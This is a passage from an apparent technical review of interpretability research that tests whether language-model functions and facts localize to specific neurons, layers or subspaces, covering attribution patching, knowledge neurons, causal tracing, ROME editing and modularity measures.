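$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}.$$

The first factor is how much the neuron's activation differs between the two versions. The second is how strongly a small change in that activation affects the answer. The calculation needs one run on each version and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives for every neuron.

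For the example pair "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", $\mathcal{L}$ is the score for "are" minus the score for "is". The numbers below are invented.

| Neuron | Activation on "keys" | Activation on "key" | Derivative | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| C | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.80 | 0 |

Neuron A responds to the plural and influences the verb. Neuron B responds even more strongly to the plural but barely affects the verb. Neuron C has the strongest influence on the verb, yet its attribution is zero because it is equally active in both versions.

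Han and colleagues calculated attributions at the last token before the answer and summed them over all pairs in a task. They selected the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. The formula assumes that the answer changes at a constant rate as the activation changes, which is wrong if the effect levels off. Hanna and colleagues found that a similar estimate for connections was often inaccurate, so they averaged the derivative over several points between the two inputs. Han and colleagues only needed to rank the neurons, and they checked the ranking by ablation.

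### Overlap within and between domains

The average Jaccard similarity between the neuron sets of two tasks was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. The difference appeared in all six models. Each model's sets are equal in size, so these figures mean that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons, and two tasks from different domains share about 6%. Two random sets would share 0.1%.

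Even within a domain, two tasks share fewer than a quarter of their top neurons. Tasks in different domains also share far more neurons than chance would predict. The four domains therefore look more like groups of tasks with partly overlapping neurons than like fixed sets of neurons.

To test whether the domains emerge without labels, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks into four groups by their overlap. These groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 means identical groupings and random groupings average 0. Because the number of groups was chosen in advance, this shows that the tasks group roughly by domain, but not that four is the natural number of groups.

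The pattern was similar in all the models. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, averaged 0.70 between models, so if one pair of tasks overlaps more than another pair in one model, the same is true in a second model about 85% of the time. The rankings can agree even if no neuron in one model has a counterpart in another.

The division looks sharper when fewer neurons are assigned to each task. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but 1.4 times for the top 5%. Neurons from all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, although language neurons also appeared in early ones.

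### Damage to each domain

Han and colleagues ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for one task while running the model on a different task, replacing those neurons' activations with their values on the alternative version of the problem. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

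The table gives the results by domain, in percentage points of accuracy for the last three columns.

| Domain | Overlap within / across | Its neurons, on its other tasks | Its neurons, on other domains | Other domains' neurons, on its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% / 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal | 14.2% / 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 12.7% / 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
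| Social | 8.6% / 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning dominates the average of 25.9 because it supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Nine of its twenty tasks are arithmetic, and some of these differ only in whether the numbers are written as digits or words. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to 19.1 points, which is still far above the damage across domains.

Language and reasoning show the clearest double dissociation, since ablating the neurons for either one hardly affects the other. The evidence that social reasoning has separate neurons is much weaker. Ablating neurons from one social task lowered performance by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points on tasks in other domains, and neither comparison in the table was statistically significant for this domain (p = 0.074 and 0.146). Each figure for other domains also pools three domains, so the table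 does not show whether social and physical reasoning are separable from each other.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) presents suggestive evidence from ablation and behavioral tests that models use shared internal mechanisms to reason about other minds and to work out what a speaker implies. This gives some reason to expect a common social mechanism, but the two abilities may also overlap because both draw on general intelligence. The same could be true of the tasks in Han and colleagues' social domain.

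The replacement values account for much of the damage, because an activation from the alternative problem pushes the model toward the wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with mean ablation. Damage within a domain fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning, from 19.6 to 6.2 for language, from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning and from 5.6 to 1.9 for social reasoning. Damage to other domains was 0.6 points in each case. Ablating the neurons still hurt their own domain more than the others, but the model could answer most questions without the information in them, especially in the physical and social tasks.

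Han and colleagues do not report ablating random neurons. This omission matters less than it would in many other experiments, because ablating another domain's neurons also controls for general damage, and doing so usually caused little harm.

Han and colleagues also gave one example of free writing, in which they zeroed the top 5% of Qwen2.5-32B's neurons for either language or physical reasoning and asked it how heat changes a rubber band. The answer was physically sound but ungrammatical without the language neurons, and grammatical but wrong without the physical reasoning neurons. A single question illustrates the dissociation but adds little evidence for it. Sets of this size are also much less specific than those in the main experiment, and ablating them across the task battery lowered scores on tasks in other domains by 16.6 points.

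### Controls for ability and wording

The domains might differ only in their prompts, so Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the others. It answered both versions correctly for 77% of language pairs, compared with 3% of formal, 5% of physical and 9% of social ones. Overlap was still 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but most of this difference came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.6, at the edge of statistical significance.

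They conclude that the division depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks. The prompts alone evidently do not produce the full pattern. But GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both versions of a reasoning problem, so there was little for attribution patching to trace. GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller and was not trained to follow instructions. Comparing successive checkpoints of a single large model would be better, since it would show whether the domains separate as the model learns to solve the tasks.

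Han and colleagues also tested whether similar wording could explain the groups. They clustered the tasks by four measures of prompt similarity. Of these, clusters based on a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences matched the four domains best, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39. Clustering by vocabulary overlap scored 0.12, while clustering by neuron overlap scored 0.78. When they held each similarity measure constant, tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains. The difference was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations for three of the measures, but only 0.14 for sentence meaning. A good part of the apparent effect of domain may therefore reflect what the prompts are about.

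These controls compare prompts but not answers. The answers to arithmetic tasks and many code tasks are numbers, while those to most language tasks are inflected words. Attribution patching is applied at the token just before the answer, where neurons that raise the scores of all numbers, or of all plural nouns, could easily rank near the top. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share a template with two solved examples. One could test whether answer type or shared templates explain the separation by having the model answer every task in the same format, such as a choice between two letters, and varying the template within each domain.

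### Shared work that minimal pairs cancel out

A minimal pair identifies the neurons that represent what differs between its two versions. In the subtraction example, these neurons might represent the number 132 or the answer 3. Neurons that parse the question, keep track of the instructions, or recognize a subtraction problem and start the procedure could behave identically in both versions and, like neuron C, score zero.

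Tasks can therefore have separate sets of top neurons and still share many of the model's components. Hanna and colleagues' finding that every circuit included every feed-forward layer also suggests such sharing. Han and colleagues' result is best read as a claim about the neurons that carry task-specific information, rather than about everything a model needs for a task.

The comparison with the brain is also less direct than the title suggests. Han and colleagues assigned many tasks to a brain network based on general knowledge of that network, without brain recordings for those tasks. This does not affect the overlap between neurons, but it weakens the claim that models divide these tasks as people do. Han and colleagues propose that the neurons are separate because this keeps computations from interfering with one another, but they did not test this explanation.

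### Why school subjects gave a different result

Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons strongly selective for a school subject and no clear diagonal in their damage matrices. Their experiment differs from Han and colleagues' in nearly every respect.

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | 24 to 123 billion |
| Domains | Four groups of school subjects | Language and three kinds of reasoning |
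| Neurons ranked by | Share of average activation | Attribution |
| Tokens used for ranking | Whole question | Last token before the answer |
| Neurons ablated | 2% | 0.1% |
| Replacement value | Zero | Value on the alternative problem |

Other evidence counts against model size, the simplest explanation. Hanna and colleagues found that formal and functional tasks separate in models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Large models don't guarantee a positive result either. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) applied the activation contrasts for arithmetic and false beliefs to models that included four of Han and colleagues' six. Zeroing the most responsive 1% of units did no more harm than zeroing random ones. Zeroing units selected for arithmetic even harmed performance on questions about beliefs more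 than zeroing units selected for beliefs.

That result suggests that the selection method matters, although Jamaa and colleagues also used different tasks and ablated the outputs of whole layers instead of feed-forward neurons. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared selection methods more directly, using English and Chinese, and found that which language looks separable depends on how neurons are ranked. When neurons were ranked by activation times gradient, a close relative of attribution patching, ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. Ablating the English neurons harmed English significantly more in only five, including the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. When neurons were ranked by differences in activation instead, the effects were significant for each language in seven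 of nine models.

Armstrong and colleagues' ranking was also limited because they averaged activations over the question and left out the answer choices. They did this to avoid a confound, since a pilot experiment had shown that the model's activations at the final token reflected the letter it was about to choose. But neurons active only while the model works out its answer, which is when Han and colleagues measured, therefore could not influence the ranking. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that neurons chosen by contribution in Llama-2-7B were far more specific to a question than neurons chosen by activation, which also favors this explanation.

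The kind of domain may matter just as much. Biology and history questions may call for the same operations on different content, whereas subtracting numbers and judging whether a chain will sink are different operations, even when both problems are in English. If neurons specialize by operation rather than by subject, both studies would be right. That explanation would contradict Armstrong and colleagues' proposal that neurons specialize only where the training text uses different tokens, because vocabulary was a poor guide to the domains of Han and colleagues' tasks.

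The two sets of results may also be more similar than they look. When Han and colleagues ablated 1% of the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the damage within domains was 4.7 times the damage across them, and at 5% it was 2.6 times. Armstrong and colleagues, who ablated 2%, report a ratio of at most 2.4 for school subjects. This comparison is rough because the two studies replaced the ablated neurons' activations with different values. Smaller sets might have given a clearer result, but Armstrong and colleagues tried sets as small as 0.5% and report that the damage was no different from ablating random neurons at any size. That is hard to reconcile with the loss of accuracy they found on school subjects at 2%.

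### An experiment that could decide

Qwen2.5 is convenient for a direct test because Armstrong and colleagues used its 1.5-billion-parameter version and Han and colleagues used its 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions. The test would need minimal pairs for school subjects. Researchers might ask which part of a cell produces energy and which part builds proteins for biology, and which king was executed in 1649 and which in 1793 for history. Each subject would need several such tasks so that researchers could select neurons using one task and test them on another.

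They would then apply both rankings to both kinds of domain in a small and a large model, using the same number of neurons, mean ablation and many random baselines. This gives eight combinations, three of which are enough to distinguish the explanations. The table shows where each explanation predicts separable neurons.

| If the cause is | Attribution, school subjects, small model | Average activation, reasoning tasks, large model | Attribution, reasoning tasks, small model |
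|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | No | Yes | No |
| Kind of domain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Selection method | Yes | No | Yes |

If none of the three combinations produced separable neurons, more than one condition would be necessary. The middle column needs no new prompts, since researchers could rank neurons by average activation on Han and colleagues' existing tasks. Jamaa and colleagues' results suggest that this would find little, which would point to the selection method. The small model is harder to test because it has to solve the problems before attribution patching can find the neurons responsible. If the 1.5-billion-parameter version fails too many of them, researchers could use the 7-billion-parameter one, which is still within the range that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

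## Factual knowledge in particular layers

Zhang and colleagues treated knowledge as one broad function when they tested T5's experts. Two influential studies instead looked for individual facts, which are about the narrowest functions a model could lose. One linked each fact to a handful of neurons, and the other linked facts to the middle feed-forward layers. Both found places where an intervention changes a model's answer, but later experiments cast doubt on whether the facts are stored there.

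### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT-Base, which has twelve layers of 3,072 neurons and fills in missing words. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored every feed-forward neuron at the position of the blank. The score uses a method called integrated gradients:

$$\text{Attr}_i = \bar{a}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{a}_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha .$$

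Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the neuron's normal activation, and $P(a)$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is set to $a$. In practice, they averaged the derivative at 20 points between zero and the normal activation, whereas attribution patching uses only one point.

A neuron can score highly because it responds to a prompt's wording. To exclude such neurons, Dai and colleagues used an average of almost nine phrasings for each relation, such as "capital of". For each phrasing they kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score, and then kept only those shared by most phrasings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, partly because they adjusted the required share of phrasings until the average for each relation was between two and five.

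Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29.0%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.2%. Zeroing the same number of highly active neurons lowered it by only 1.5%. However, the integral above equals $P(\bar{a}_i) - P(0)$, which is the drop in probability from zeroing neuron $i$ alone. The method therefore selects neurons that lower the probability when zeroed individually, so the drop from zeroing them together is partly a result of the selection.

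Text from the web gives more independent evidence. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on sentences that contained the subject but not necessarily the answer.

The neurons seem to correspond to relations at least as much as to single facts. On average, two facts shared 1.23 neurons if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they didn't. Dai and colleagues then tried to erase four whole relations. For each one, they zeroed the write vectors of the 20 neurons that recurred most often across its facts.

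| Relation erased | Its perplexity, before and after | Change in perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+107%) | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28 → 38 (+37%) | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128%) | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 → 140 (+141%) | +10.1% |

This looks like a double dissociation, but the other relations are reported only as an average, and there is no random baseline. BERT also predicted some of these facts poorly to begin with, since a perplexity of 1,450 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.07% for the correct answer. The method scores neurons at the blank, mostly in the top layers, so it could select neurons that make all occupations more likely, whoever the sentence is about. The same doubt about the type of answer applies to Han and colleagues' reasoning tasks.

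### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts by damaging a prompt and then repairing the model's activations one place at a time. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the method, called causal tracing, with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It takes three runs:

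1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. **Corrupted run.** Random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001.
3. **Restored run.** The noise stays, but one internal state, such as the vector for the last token of "Needle" at a middle layer, gets its value from the clean run.

If the restored run gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.40 (an invented figure), the state's effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the probability lost to the noise.

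Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the run corrupted with noise. Restoring feed-forward outputs had the largest effect at the last token of the subject, in layers centered on layer 17, where it raised the probability to 15.0%, recovering about a third of what the noise had removed. Restoring attention outputs at the same token raised the probability by only 1.6 percentage points. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve information about the subject, and attention in later layers copies it to the end of the prompt.

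The location is much less precise than one layer. Restoring a single feed-forward layer's output generally had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten layers at a time, about a fifth of the network. Restoration also shows only that a state is enough to recover some of the correct answer's probability when the subject is corrupted, not that the state is necessary in the intact model.

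Meng and colleagues found similar traces in models other than GPT-2, with up to 20 billion parameters. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that when the question is spoken, the largest feed-forward effects are again in the middle layers of the language model, although the layers that process the audio also contribute.

### Editing a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues reasoned that if a middle layer stores facts, changing its weights should change a fact. Let $k$ be the list of all the neurons' activations in a layer, and $W$ the matrix whose columns are their write vectors, so that the layer outputs $Wk$. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), records the activations $k_*$ at the last token of the subject. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that would make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. Finally, it replaces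 $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ records how strongly each pair of neurons fires together on Wikipedia text, the same quantity as MoEfication's co-activation score. The edit uses $C$ to change the outputs for other inputs as little as possible.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the false answer was more likely than the true one for essentially every original prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the true answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Editing through Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons hardly worked, raising the share of original prompts for which the false answer was more likely from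 22.2% to only 28.7%.

On average, ROME worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that these layers store facts. But they conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well, in which case no fact would need its own layer.

### Tracing does not predict where an edit will work

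Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing using averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They restored five feed-forward layers at a time and found that many facts peaked well outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. They then edited every fact at each of nine layers and scored the result as

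$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work better in layers where that fact has a large tracing effect.

Facts with larger tracing effects were not generally easier to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, they were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and rewrite score. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

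ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which leaves little variance for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also ran the comparison on four variants of the editing problem that they thought might fit tracing better. They used ROME, MEMIT (which spreads an edit over several layers), and fine-tuning of either one or five layers. The table gives the largest additional share of variance that tracing explained with any of these four methods, after accounting for which layer was edited.

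| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Variance added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Produce a new, false answer | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer that the model gave with a noisy subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the right answer less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the right answer more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Produce the right answer despite a noisy subject | 3.2 points |

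ROME's high success rate cannot explain all of these small numbers. In tracing reversal with ROME, the choice of layer explained only 29.4% of the variance. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing added only 1.5 percentage points. Fact forcing came closest to showing a real connection with tracing, but it has the same noisy input and the same aim as tracing, and it has little practical use. Tracing was almost useless for erasing a fact, the task where knowing the fact's location should help most.

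Because most facts may be spread over so many layers that any edit touches part of them, Hase and colleagues looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For ROME's standard edits on these facts, tracing still added only 0.2 points.

The two methods can disagree because restoring a state shows where the model carries information about the answer, while changing a weight shows where new information can enter and override the old. These places need not match, because each layer adds its output to a running total. Suppose layers 14 to 18 together add 5 to the score of "Seattle". An edit in layer 6 that adds 8 to the score of "Paris" would make the model answer "Paris", even if the later layers still added 5 to "Seattle".

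Much as Meng and colleagues had conjectured, Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They find this surprising because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Both teams cite the same study of BERT, but Meng and colleagues cite it as evidence that layers can be swapped with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite it as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

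According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), causal tracing was still a central tool for interpretability and editing research. But editing can be done without it, as in *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgments that applies ROME at a software package's default layer without tracing.

### Grammar neurons found by the same method

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' method to the grammatical rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns, and "these" and "those" with plural ones. In BERT, the method found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural words. It therefore finds a few neurons for a grammatical rule as readily as for a fact, and both kinds of neuron are in the topmost layers.

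Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "two", "both" and "several", although the search had not used these words. That suggests a general role in marking plurals. But zeroing the neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which occurs more often with plurals but can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, rather than a grammatical rule.

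Ablating these neurons reversed the model's preference between a grammatical and an ungrammatical phrase in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Such neurons can shift the probabilities while the rest of the model still determines the answer.

They also ran causal tracing on grammar and did not see the division between middle feed-forward layers and later attention layers that Meng and colleagues had seen for facts. Many individual facts did not show this division either.

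Then they tested whether ROME changes what a model knows or only how it completes certain phrases. An edited model should pass two tests:

- **Symmetry.** If the capital of Canada is now Rome, then Rome is the capital of Canada.
- **Synonyms.** If a lawyer now treats a toothache, a lawyer also treats tooth pain.

In GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, ROME changed the answer to the original prompt at least 96% of the time, but its scores on both tests were much lower. After an edit changed the answer for a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, the answer for tooth pain was still a dentist. Changing "the authors are" to "the authors is" had no effect on "the pilots are".

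Editing a fact should also change what follows from it. If an edit changes a man's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer for where he studied should change from Dublin to Boston. Niu and colleagues cite earlier work in which edits carried over to about 90% of paraphrases but only about 50% of such consequences.

Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of words that do not amount to knowledge. The synonym test supports this better than the symmetry test. In their symmetry example, the edited model completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", which is still a reasonable answer because nothing in the edit implied that Rome was no longer Italy's capital. Meng and colleagues had also acknowledged that a model stores each direction of a fact separately, so changing both takes two edits. A model could fail the symmetry test even if it stored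 each direction in one well-defined place. The results are therefore stronger evidence against calling the patterns knowledge than against localization.

### Neurons for single people and places

Defenders of localization can reply that it may still be a good guide to how a model works, even if it is a poor guide to editing. Even Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with revealing the importance of the last subject token. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) offer a stronger reply in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for neurons that represent one person or place, regardless of what is asked about that person or place.

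Their method reads each neuron's activation at the last token of a name, in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". It rescales the activations by the neuron's usual mean and spread, then ranks neurons by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

which favors neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. For 200 well-known names in Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six of the 28 layers 99% of the time.

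Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 lowered the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1 to 0.123, on a scale where 0 is recall for an unknown name. Recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test. This is strong evidence that the neurons' effects are specific, but multiplying by −3 reverses and triples a neuron's contribution instead of just removing it, which may give later layers false information.

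Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X an average vector for all the names, and then activated the neuron for one name. On 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, its five most likely next tokens included the right answer 63.3% of the time. This fell to 1.8% with the average vector alone or with another name's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each name, which probably inflates the success rate somewhat.

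These neurons seem to trigger the recall of facts rather than store them. The Obama neuron is in an early layer, and later layers still have to supply his wife's name. Yona and colleagues describe such neurons as giving access to factual circuits spread through the network. They also found much weaker and less consistent effects in most of the other six models they tested.

The same neuron usually ranked first when a name was misspelled or shortened to an acronym, and when Paris was written in several languages, which suggests that it responds to the entity rather than the spelling. But in their list of neurons, Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The method reads activations at the last token of the name, which is probably identical in each pair, so at least some of these neurons may respond to a word rather than to an entity,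 much as Niu and colleagues would expect.

### More than one route to the same fact

Recent work suggests that a model needs several layers to retrieve a fact and often has a backup set. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for a minimal set of layers that must process the name in prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They gave all the other layers activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the real activations in the other layers.

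In tests of 2,000 facts in each of two models, the necessary processing in Llama 3.1 8B ended at layer 4.6 on average and skipped only 0.7 layers before that, so it was close to an unbroken run of early layers. In Qwen3 8B, it ended at layer 8.0 on average and skipped 2.0 layers.

When the search continued into deeper layers, it found a different sufficient set for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative sets were longer and ended near the middle of the network. For about a third of facts, the early part of one set worked with the later part of the other.

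Hochman and colleagues use this to explain the gap between localizing and editing. An edit can succeed at any stage the model needs to reach the answer, whether or not that stage stores the fact. However, they found the alternative routes by interfering with the model, and the model may not use them in normal operation. They also searched only a few of the possible combinations of layers, so there may be more routes.

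If a model can use a second route, deleting a fact from one set of layers might not remove it. Hochman and colleagues did not delete any facts, so this is only a prediction. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that a model uses different subsets of its parameters for the same fact in different tasks, and that facts it learns on one task often fail to appear on others. A deletion that works for fill-in-the-blank prompts might therefore also leave the fact available for another kind of question.

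Overwriting a fact also leaves traces. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME's update has such a simple mathematical form that the edited layer and relation can be identified from the weights. A good test of removal would involve prompting the model for the deleted fact in new wording, in other tasks and in other languages, and then checking whether brief training on unrelated facts brings it back.

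### Changing one fact without a separate module

Localizing facts to layers provides little evidence about whether a model has separable modules. Causal tracing places most facts in overlapping ranges of layers, so ablating one of those ranges would harm many facts at once. Facts as a whole could still be separable from grammar or arithmetic, but Meng et al. and Hase et al. measured only factual recall, so their results don't show whether ablating those layers would also harm other abilities.

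ROME can nevertheless change one fact and leave similar ones mostly intact, and it does so without finding neurons that belong to that fact. An example with two neurons shows how. Suppose their activations are 2 and 1 for the Space Needle, and 1 and 2 for the Eiffel Tower. If $C$ is computed from these two subjects alone, ROME adds $\tfrac{2}{3}\Lambda$ to the first neuron's write vector and subtracts $\tfrac{1}{3}\Lambda$ from the second's. The layer's output then changes by

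$$2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3}\Lambda - 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}\Lambda = \Lambda \ \text{ for the Space Needle,} \qquad 1 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3}\Lambda - 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}\Lambda = 0 \ \text{ for the Eiffel Tower.}$$

Both neurons are active for both subjects, and zeroing either one would change the output for both. The edit still affects only one subject because it depends on the combination of activations. A real layer has thousands of neurons but represents far more subjects than that, so the separation is only approximate.

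## Separation in subspaces when neurons are shared

An ablation, like a ROME edit, can act on a combination of activations. Researchers can remove one direction from the activation space and leave the others unchanged, instead of setting a neuron to zero. This may separate two functions even when no set of neurons does.

### Two functions that share two neurons

Suppose one function computes a number $p$, another computes $q$, and a layer stores both in two neurons whose activations can be negative:

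$$a_1 = 0.6p - 0.8q, \qquad a_2 = 0.8p + 0.6q .$$

Later layers recover the numbers as $p = 0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2$ and $q = -0.8a_1 + 0.6a_2$. If $p = 5$ and $q = 10$, the activations are $a_1 = -5$ and $a_2 = 10$. The table shows what later layers recover after each ablation.

| Ablated | Activations left | $p$ recovered | $q$ recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5, 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Neuron 1 | 0, 10 | 8 | 6 |
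| Neuron 2 | −5, 0 | −3 | 4 |
| Direction (0.6, 0.8) | −8, 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Direction (−0.8, 0.6) | 3, 4 | 5 | 0 |

Ablating either neuron corrupts both numbers. Rotating the neurons' axes by 53 degrees gives two directions that show a double dissociation, because ablating either direction removes one number and leaves the other exactly right.

A rotation can separate the two functions only if they use perpendicular directions. Suppose instead that $a_1 = p + 0.6q$ and $a_2 = 0.8q$. The layer writes $p$ along (1, 0) and $q$ along (0.6, 0.8), and no rotation can give each its own axis. A more general linear map can, since $a_1 - 0.75a_2 = p$ and $1.25a_2 = q$. This map stretches some directions more than others. The ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, called the condition number, is 2 here and 1 for any rotation. The condition number grows without limit as the directions for $p$ and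 $q$ get closer to parallel.

### A hierarchy of maps

Saha and colleagues use these distinctions to define three levels of modularity. They look for a matrix $Q$ that turns a network's activation vector $h$ into three blocks,

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}}\,],$$

with one block for each of two functions and a third for everything else. To ablate a function, they apply $Q$, set its block to zero, and apply the inverse of $Q$. The levels differ in which matrices they allow:

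- **Permutations** only reorder the units, so each block is a set of units.
- **Orthogonal maps** also allow rotations, so each block is a subspace perpendicular to the others.
- **Invertible maps** allow any reversible linear map whose condition number stays below a limit, so the subspaces need not be perpendicular.

Each level includes the one before it. The strictest level at which two functions separate therefore shows how the network arranges them.

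For recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps, they trained $Q$ together with two linear readouts. One readout had to solve task A from $z_A$ alone, and the other had to solve task B from $z_B$ alone. They then ablated each block while the network ran and summarized the damage in a double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(\min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B),\; 0\big).$$

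Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own block is missing, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the drops when the other task's block is missing. The index is positive only if the smaller of $s_A$ and $s_B$ exceeds the larger of $c_A$ and $c_B$.

In one experiment, networks received noisy motion and color signals and had to report whichever one a cue named. Before ablation, accuracy was 87.2% on both tasks. Ablating the motion block lowered it to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on color, and ablating the color block lowered it to 55.8% on color and 84.6% on motion. Subtracting the larger unintended drop (3.6 points) from the smaller intended drop (31.4 points) gives an index of about 0.28. Chance accuracy on these tasks is 50%, so an ablation that reduced accuracy to chance would score at most 0.37. Only general invertible maps worked here, while permutations and orthogonal maps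 scored close to zero.

### Recurrent networks with and without specialized units

The main experiment used networks of 256 units trained on eleven tasks. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger.

The result depended on the activation function. With softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, 74% of units specialized in one of the two tasks. The index was already 0.59 for sets of units, compared with 0.73 for orthogonal maps and 0.70 for invertible ones. (The best invertible map cannot be worse than the best orthogonal one, so the small decrease reflects an imperfect search or noise.) With tanh, which limits activations to between −1 and 1, only 30% of units specialized. The index was 0.00 for units chosen by their activity and 0.08 for the best permutation found, but 0.37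 for orthogonal maps and 0.47 for invertible ones.

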